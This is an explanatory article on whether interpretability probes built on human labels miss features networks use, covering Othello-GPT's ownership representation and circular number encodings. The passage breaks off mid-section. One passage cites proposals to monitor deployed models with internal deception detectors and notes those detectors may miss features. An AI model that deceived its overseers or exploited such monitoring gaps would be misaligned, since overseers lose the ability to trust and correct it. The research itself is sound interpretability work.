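# Can interpretability probes built on human concepts miss the features a neural network uses?

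## What does a probe measure, and how can it miss something?

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote, and in almost all cases its developers do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to recover those mechanisms. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property of the input from the numbers inside a network. The property might be the tense of a verb or the presence of a dog in a photograph. If the predictions hold up on new data, the numbers contain information about the property. If they do not, researchers have often concluded that the property is absent or that the network cannot use it, as Belinkov documented in *Probing Classifiers*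 (2021), a critical review of the method. But people choose the properties that probes test for, and a network may sort its inputs in other ways.

### Activations, layers and features

A network processes an input in stages called layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the process for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The word "cat" might become token 1777, then a list that starts with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. Each layer adds information from the surrounding words to these lists and passes on new lists of the same length, often more than a thousand numbers each. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next.

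An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Picturing an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number is helpful because much of the argument about probes is about where these points lie.

A feature is a property of the input that a network's activations carry, whether or not people have a name for it. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) applies it to any concept or relation that earlier work has tried to measure or manipulate inside a network. That is reasonable for a survey, but it excludes any property that nobody has looked for, so it can't describe the features that researchers have missed.

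### How researchers build a probe

*What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), an early and simple example of the procedure, probed word embeddings for part of speech, gender, case, number and tense. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the contexts in which a word occurs. The labels came from treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish. Köhn paired each word's embedding with its label, fitted a classifier to some of the pairs and tested it on others. To probe a network with many layers, a researcher follows the same steps with activations recorded at a chosen layer, without changing the network.

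A probe's score means little without something to compare it to. Köhn compared scores with a lower bound, which was the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and with an approximate upper bound. Accuracy is limited because a fixed embedding cannot distinguish the present tense "put" from the past tense "put". The better embeddings came close to the upper bound on every task, and with one widely used type of embedding, the probe identified the part of speech correctly 94.4% of the time.

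Köhn's classifier was linear, which means that it could only take a weighted sum of the numbers. For a yes-or-no property the formula of a linear probe is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w · h is the sum obtained by multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training consists of choosing w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With more than two classes, w becomes a table of weights W with one row per class, and the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1.

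Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and training a probe for "there is a dog in this photograph" produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A photograph with activation (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, which σ converts to a probability of 0.98. A photograph with activation (1, 3) scores 2×1 − 1×3 − 1 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. The line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1 separates "dog" from "no dog", and w is the direction at right angles to it. Moving an activation along w changes its score fastest, while moving it parallel to the line, by any multiple of (1, 2), leaves its score unchanged.

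This simplicity limits what a linear probe can detect. Köhn proved that a linear classifier gives each class a single convex region, so if two points belong to a class, every point on the straight line between them does too. If the photographs with dogs sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0). A linear probe that classified all four correctly would have to put (0, 0) in both classes, which is impossible, so it can get at most three right. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates can classify all four correctly, since the product is positive for photographs with dogs and negative for those without.

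### From thermometers to concept vectors

Belinkov traces the method to Köhn's paper and to work by Gupta and colleagues in the same year. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compares its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost continuously to 31% after the last.

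That result looks paradoxical because a layer cannot add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that later layers rearrange the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In their example, the raw bytes of an image file showing a lion hold more information than the picture on the screen, but a person would need to see the picture to recognize the lion and run away in time. A probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to a particular kind of classifier, and a low score does not rule out that the property is fully present.

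Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the same construction into a tool that lets users supply their own concepts. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes (some experiments used only 30 pictures per concept), and a linear classifier is trained to separate the network's activations for these pictures from those for random ones. The "concept activation vector" is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The method then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reports the share of zebra photographs for which it would. Because any random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with new random pictures and discarded concepts with unstable results. They described the method as a translation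 from the network's space into a space of human concepts, and acknowledged that it may leave parts of the network's space unexplained.

By the mid-2020s, researchers were using linear probes much more widely. *LPASS* (2025), which uses them to detect security vulnerabilities in code, lists earlier work on document ranking, hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). Lee and colleagues survey studies from 2025 that also cover political perspective, persuasion, refusal and truthfulness. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that signals from inside a network could also be used to monitor deployed systems, much as content moderation is now, and they think a deception detector might be worth having even if it is only correlational. If detectors are used this way, the features they miss matter in practice.

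### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for expecting a weighted sum to be enough is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store features as directions in activation space. An old observation about word embeddings made the hypothesis attractive. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the embedding for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen", as though gender were a single direction that one could add or remove. Braun notes that much of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so later layers can easily work with a feature that lies along a direction. The final layer of a typical image classifier is also itself a linear classifier, so, as Alain and Bengio point out, training directly pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable at that layer's input.

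If the linear representation hypothesis holds for a feature, a linear probe with the right labels and enough data should find it. A linear probe is also less able than a more complex one to compute the property itself from information the network never combines, which would make a high score uninformative about the network. These two advantages made linear probes the default. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the literature they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

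The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that all the features a network uses are straight directions, has counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, and Braun considers it almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak version says only that some features are straight directions. Lee and colleagues object that no evidence could refute it, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose replacing the general claim with claims about a specific feature in a given model, layer and set of inputs. The feature would count as linearly represented there if some weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, whereas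 experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Linear probes therefore have to be tested on each new feature, because the hypothesis cannot guarantee that they will work.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output as expected. To test for use, researchers perform a causal intervention, editing the activations and observing what the network does. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known example in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

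A probe can decode a property that the network does not use. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits while the network's weights were still random. Even so, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers. The probes could identify the digit even though the network had not yet learned its task and so was not using that information. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore treat a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

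The opposite combination, a feature that the network uses and that probes with human labels do not reveal, can come about in several ways.

### Four ways to miss a feature

Sometimes the researcher has chosen the right variable and labelled it correctly, and the network tracks it, but in a form the probe cannot read. This is a format mismatch. Suppose someone tried to tell the hour from the height of the tip of a clock's hour hand. The height is the same at three and at nine. Tilting the ruler would not help, because the reading on any straight ruler rises for half of the hand's circuit and falls for the other half, so most readings match two different hours. A linear probe that must give the hour as one number has the same problem, and a linear yes-or-no probe fails on the four dog photographs for a similar reason.

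A probe with the right labels can also miss a property because its signal is weak. The network uses the property, but the property accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so a summary of only the strongest patterns would leave it out. A probe may still find such a feature with enough labelled examples, but it may not with few. Researchers also sometimes reduce the activations before training a probe. To handle layers of several million numbers, Alain and Bengio kept a random subset in one experiment and averaged over regions of the image in another. Steps like these could discard a weak signal. In cases of both format mismatch and weak signal, researchers test for the right property but the probe fails to detect it.

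Label mismatch, in which the network tracks a different variable from the one the researcher labelled, is harder to classify. Suppose a tennis coach's notebook records whether the server or the receiver won each point, and a reader wants to know which points Anna won. If Anna serves half the time and both players are equally good, the entries match her wins no better than chance, even though they are complete and accurate. This is a failure to ask, because a probe with the labels "server" and "receiver" would have succeeded. Yet it produces a low score, just as a failure of the probe does. And if the notebook also records who served, a reader can combine the two entries to work out which points Anna won, so the mismatch also looks like a format problem. The best-known case of this ambiguity is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello.

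If a network uses a property for which people have no concept, nobody can write the labels needed to probe for it, so there is not even a low score to notice. For example, a supermarket's ordering software might group lemons, candles and batteries because their sales rise and fall together, for a reason no one in the trade has described. An auditor who checks the software against the categories "dairy", "household" and "seasonal" may get good results for all three and never learn that the group exists. A more powerful probe would not help, because it would still need labels. Belinkov lists the need to define properties in advance among the method's inherent limits, and adds that in practice it ties researchers to existing annotated datasets, often in English. Methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, are partly an attempt to get around this limit. Sparse autoencoders learn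 to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Suppose a particular network uses some feature at one of its layers, for a given task and set of inputs, in the sense that editing the feature changes the output as expected. Could probes trained on human labels score no better at that layer than a sensible baseline? Or could it be that nobody trains a probe for the feature, because nobody has thought of it or has a name for it? If either can happen, is it rare and confined to toy examples, or does it happen regularly in networks that do difficult things well?

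## Has a probe with human labels ever missed what a network was tracking?

The clearest documented case comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, researchers labelled each square of the board as black, white or empty and probed a small network for these labels. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. In 2023, a second group probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes got more than 99% of squares right with these labels.

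### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other, four of them start in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no legal move misses a turn. Since lines can run across the whole board, one move can change discs far away, and the same disc may change colour several times during a game.

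In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, its activations are lists of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good.

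On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data with no games that began with C5, one of the four opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Labels for black and white

A short program can work out the board from a list of moves, so Li and colleagues had correct labels for every square in every position. Linear probes trained on these labels had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on a network with random weights. Training the network seemed to have added little that a weighted sum could extract.

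They then tried a nonlinear probe, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), which computes weighted sums, sets negative sums to zero (ReLU) and classifies the result. Its error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer, but never fell below 25.4% on the random network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a probe this flexible might itself have computed the board. The comparison with the random network is evidence against this, and a causal intervention is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used the unedited information. The network's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

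Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly. If they were right, the linear representation hypothesis failed for the most important variable in the network's task.

### Labels for mine and yours

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the network that Li and colleagues had trained, while no linear probe for the old black and white labels exceeded 75.0%.

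Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found the same gap at every layer. Their linear probes had these accuracies:

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
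| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

In the column that doesn't use black and white labels, information about the board becomes steadily easier to read until the sixth layer. A researcher who had only the black and white column would conclude that the network learns nothing more about the board after the first layer.

Ownership suits the task because, under the rules, whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same squares would be legal.

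To test whether the network uses ownership, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for one square, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at each layer. They counted an error for each legal move on the altered board that the network left out and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 test positions, adding the direction reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues, which left 0.12. Adding an "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attended only to every other move, and so to only one player's moves.

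A probe can decode ownership in places where the network does not use it. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, although probe accuracy there was near its peak. Linear probes could also read ownership in single-layer networks, but editing it did not change the networks' moves as expected.

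### Why a weighted sum cannot recover colour

A little algebra shows how a network can hold all the information about colour while a linear probe for colour finds none. Let c be the colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Let o be its ownership, with +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let t be the turn, with +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. There are four cases:

| Turn (t) | Ownership (o) | Colour (c) |
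|---|---|---|
| Black to move, +1 | Mine, +1 | Black, +1 |
| Black to move, +1 | Yours, −1 | White, −1 |
| White to move, −1 | Mine, +1 | White, −1 |
| White to move, −1 | Yours, −1 | Black, +1 |

In every row, c = o × t. Suppose the four cases are equally likely and a layer stores only o and t. Any linear probe for colour then has the form αo + βt + γ, with constants α, β and γ. Fitting the probe by least squares means choosing the constants that minimise the average of (c − αo − βt − γ)².

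Over the four cases, o, t and c each average zero. The product of any two of them equals the third, so these products average zero as well, which means that colour is uncorrelated with both ownership and turn. When one multiplies out the square, all the cross terms therefore vanish and the average error is

1 + α² + β² + γ²

This is smallest when all three constants are zero, so the best linear probe predicts 0 whatever the activation and explains none of the variation in colour. A probe that outputs probabilities, like the ones in the Othello studies, does no better, since its best output is 50% for each colour in all four cases.

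As with the four dog photographs, a nonlinear probe succeeds by multiplying the two numbers. With the ReLU function this takes only two intermediate sums, because ReLU(o + t) + ReLU(−o − t) − 1 equals o × t in each row. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues may well have done something similar. If so, the network had worked out the board, as they claimed, and the probe did the last step, translating ownership into colour.

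A linear probe for colour also succeeds if the researcher uses only positions with black to move, because t is then always +1 and colour equals ownership. Mixing the two players' turns makes the relation between colour and ownership cancel out.

### Where the 75% came from

The linear probes could have reached 75% accuracy without detecting colour because they chose among three labels, one of which was "empty".

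After n moves, 60 − n of the 64 squares are empty, so on average a little under half the board is empty over a game. Emptiness is easy to decode because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues decoded it with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 73%.

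Who placed a disc also gives a clue to its present colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such clues predict the board, as part of a method for comparing probe scores with what simpler information would allow. Garg gave classifiers a summary of the move list that recorded who had placed each disc and how long ago, but left out all the flips. For colour, the best classifier got 80% of squares right and a linear one got 76%, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations got only 74.5%. For ownership, the linear probe got 98.6%, compared with 81% for the best classifier.

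A linear probe with ordinary human labels did no better than a sensible baseline on a network that was tracking every flip. Disc placement alone is enough to explain the probe's score, though Garg's result does not prove that the probe relied on it. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, and treats their accuracies as lower bounds. That caveat matters most for the nonlinear colour probe, which reached 89.2% in Garg's tests and 98.7% in those of Nanda and colleagues.

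### What else the network tracks

Once researchers had usable labels for the board, they could look for other features. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether a disc had just flipped, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced the average number of errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this feature too. The researchers had not expected this feature, because a transformer has too few layers to update the board one move at a time.

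Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each neuron, a unit that computes an intermediate value within a layer, with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions were about whether particular squares were mine, yours or empty, which had just flipped and where the last move was. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they numbered 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's output. In one typical rule, a square is empty, the next on the diagonal is yours and the one after that is mine, which makes the empty square a legal move. Switching off the neurons for such a pattern harmed predictions that depended on it much more than predictions that depended on another pattern, but the effect was incomplete, so Singh and colleagues infer that their account leaves out other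 mechanisms.

Late in the game, the network may also use more than the board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network may have shortcuts for nearly full boards, perhaps based on whether an empty square is surrounded by discs or lies on the border. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so any shortcuts would work alongside the board.

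Even the successful probes left out some structure. They represented the board with 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them to score every pair. It matched the 99% accuracy of linear probes with a little over half as many adjustable numbers. The label vectors needed only two dimensions, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating "mine" from "yours". The probe's design builds in the separation of squares and labels, so its accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the network has this structure. But edits based on the shared vectors also changed the predicted moves correctly in almost every case.

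### Does the network have a model of the game?

Othello-GPT became well known as evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a model of the world behind them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats it as a convincing example. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that their internal representations matched closely after a linear mapping. They consider this stronger evidence than the probe results. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, even those trained on the full set of random games had error rates of 2.8% to 6.2%, compared with less than 0.1% for one move.

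Othello-GPT's top prediction is almost always a legal move, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game to about 7%. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no disc, and playing a move that only the opponent could make.

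Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks further on small sets of examples whose labels depended only on the board, then checked how the networks extended these labels to new games. A network that relies on the board should treat two move lists alike if and only if they lead to the same position. The Othello networks instead tended to group positions by which next moves were legal.

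The interventions partly answer this challenge, since changing the network's internal representation of one disc changes its moves. Both findings can be true if the network works out the board to find the legal moves, but relies mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new. The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That version did not consistently treat the same board as the same position, and it produced mostly invalid games when a few moves were replaced with other legal ones.

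### Did the probe fail, or the question?

Othello-GPT is a case of label mismatch, in which the probe's labels describe a disc's colour but the network tracks its owner. The attention heads follow one player at a time, many neurons fit rules about ownership, and adding a single direction is enough to change a disc's owner. This evidence favours label mismatch over format mismatch, in which the network stores colour as a product of two other variables.

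How much researchers missed because of the human labels depends on the probe. With only linear probes, now the default, they would have concluded that the network had learned little about the board. The nonlinear probe found the board using the same labels, so Li and colleagues knew the network represented it, but they missed which variable the network used and took a simple code for a complicated one. The nonlinear probe's high score could not correct this mistake, because a probe that can multiply will score well on colour whether the network stores colour or ownership.

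The missing variable was also a concept every Othello player uses, the distinction between "my discs" and "your discs", but people had not thought to use it as a label. Hazineh and colleagues call this the more natural way to describe the board for a network that plays both sides. It was easy to test because the rules are fully known, a program can label any position, and there are only a few sensible ways to describe a disc. A network trained on ordinary text offers none of these advantages, and a low probe score there would not show which labels to try next.

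## What if a familiar quantity is stored in an unfamiliar shape?

In a format mismatch, the labels are right, unlike those used with Othello-GPT, but the network stores the variable in a shape the probe isn't designed to detect. The best-studied such shape is a circle, and the usual example is the days of the week.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer stores the day of the week in two numbers, as a point on a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k has the activation

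h = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart on the circle, and Sunday is next to Monday. Because no two days share a point, anyone who knows the code can tell the day without error.

A researcher who does not know it might train a linear probe to predict the day's number. The weighted sum with the smallest average squared error is

3 − cos(2πk/7) − 2.08 sin(2πk/7)

and it gives these predictions:

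| Day | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.0 |

Rounded to the nearest whole number, only three of the predictions are right. Monday comes out as Wednesday and Sunday as Friday, because the label drops from 6 to 0 between two neighbouring points and a weighted sum cannot follow the drop. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the label that it explains, is 0.66. For n evenly spaced values the formula is

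R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(π/n))

which gives 0.63 for the twelve months and approaches 0.61 as n grows.

The researcher could instead give the linear probe seven outputs, one per day, and use each day's coordinates as the weights for its output. At the point for day k, the output for day j is cos(2π(j − k)/7), which is 1 for the correct day and at most about 0.62 for any other, so choosing the day with the highest output is always correct. A linear probe trained to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle would also make no errors. All of these probes take weighted sums of the same two numbers, so whether the researcher concludes that the layer stores the day linearly depends on how they encoded the label.

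A linear probe can detect some yes-or-no labels but not others. It succeeds for "weekend" because a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest, but no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

The figure of 0.66 is calculated from the circle alone, so the score in a particular network may differ. A real activation has thousands of entries, and seven points in such a space rarely lie exactly in one plane. A linear probe for the day's number may be able to use small deviations from the plane to score higher.

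### Adding by rotation

Researchers first worked out in detail how a network computes with circles by studying one much smaller than a language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, in which whole numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which the network first memorised while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right too.

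The trained network adds numbers by rotating points on circles. This suits the task because a full turn ends where it began, so the return from 112 to 0 needs no extra step. A network could also add by storing numbers as lengths along a line and laying them end to end, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares to using a slide rule.

The calculation has three stages. The network first turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Its middle stages then combine the two inputs using the standard identities

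cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

which give the point reached by turning through wa and then through wb. For each possible answer c, the output stage computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c, the output stage only takes a weighted sum.

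If the network used only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. With frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

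Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the predicted cosines for the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The network therefore uses the circles that can be decoded from it.

Given only the five circles, a linear probe for the number itself would explain about 0.6% of the variation in the numbers from 0 to 112. (Each frequency k contributes 1/(2 sin²(πk/113)) to the explained variance, which makes 5.9 in total out of 1,064.) The score is low because neighbouring numbers are far apart on these circles. At frequency 52, adding 1 moves the point almost half a turn. Yet a linear probe with 113 outputs could identify every number, and the network's output stage reads the circles in this way.

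### Weekdays and months in language models

A network trained only on modular addition might be a special case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They needed a way to distinguish a feature that requires two dimensions from two separate features that happen to appear together.

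A feature is called reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a feature for place names. If each breed of dog has its own direction, the breeds are parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. However the axes are turned, a point's horizontal coordinate restricts its vertical one to at most two values, so the two aren't independent, and most points have non-zero values on both, so they are usually active together.

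Real activations are too noisy for a strict test, so Engels and colleagues used two graded measures. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least. The second is the largest share of points that lie in a thin band around a straight line. A feature is more likely to be irreducible if the first number is high and the second is low. They applied both measures to 1,000 groups of directions that a sparse autoencoder, trained without labels, had found in the language model GPT-2. They had already spotted circles for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months by eye, and these ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

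To test whether models use such circles, the researchers gave them questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then trained a linear probe with two outputs to map the activation at the day's name onto a circle. They moved the resulting point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

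GPT-2 also has both circles, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about what guessing would give. So finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

These features are easier to probe than the paper's title can suggest. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, which is why their two-output linear probe could find them. A linear probe misses a circle only if the probe's labels force the values onto a line or group days that are not neighbours. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and do not know whether such features are rare or their search was too weak.

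### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary numbers do not start again after 7 or 12, but written in decimal they have a last digit that repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models store numbers on helices and add them by combining angles, much as the modular addition network does. A helix is a circle stretched along an axis, like a spiral staircase. In its simplest form, the number n sits at

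(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

so 27 and 37 are at the same angle but different heights. Theirs is one of several studies that have found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

A linear probe can recover more from a helix than from a circle, because it can read the size of the number from the helix's height. The last digit is harder to recover. If the layer had only the circle with period 10, a linear probe predicting the digit as a number would explain about 63% of its variation, and a yes-or-no probe for "even" would fail because odd and even numbers alternate around the circle. Adding a component with period 2 would fix the probe for "even", since cos(πn) is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. To tell whether a linear probe will work, researchers therefore need to know which periods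 the network has learned as well as the label.

### Does the model calculate on the weekday circle?

The modular addition network adds by rotating around circles, and larger models have a weekday circle that affects their answers. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B also adds by rotating around such circles and found that it uses ordinary base-10 addition instead. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

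To find where the model combines the starting day or month with the number of steps, they first searched each layer for a small set of directions whose contents they could copy from one question to another with a predictable effect on the answer. The two come together in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Circular probes recovered the weekday circle at the day's name in every layer, but could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the familiar circle was missing where the model was doing the calculation.

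Next, the researchers copied the contents of these directions from one task to another. When they copied from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the opposite way, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. When copying from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, so layer 18 had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The model had often computed the right sum even when it got a month question wrong, since copying from these questions into an addition problem produced the correct number in 63% of cases.

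Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain addition problems to find circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Editing activations along these probes' directions changed the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours in the expected way, though the edits had to be ten times the circles' normal size. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that write to these circles. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

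These results narrow Engels and colleagues' claim but do not contradict their experiments. Moving the point on the weekday circle changes the answer because later layers use the circle at the day's name to identify which day the question is about, but this does not show that they calculate by moving around it. The evidence for base-10 addition comes from one model and from questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into "February".

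A researcher who probed layer 18 for a circle with period 7 would have found little, even though the model was working out the day there. The layer did contain circles, but their periods suited decimal numbers rather than weeks.

### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

Drawing a circle through the seven days suggests that the positions between them also mean something, such as late Monday evening, but this is disputed. Engels and colleagues found some support for it in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" moved the activation for a day towards the previous or next one.

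Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the shape by moving the model's activations along it in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer 28 activations for each day that could be the answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve between two days, in 50 steps, and compared the effect with moving in a straight line between the same days.

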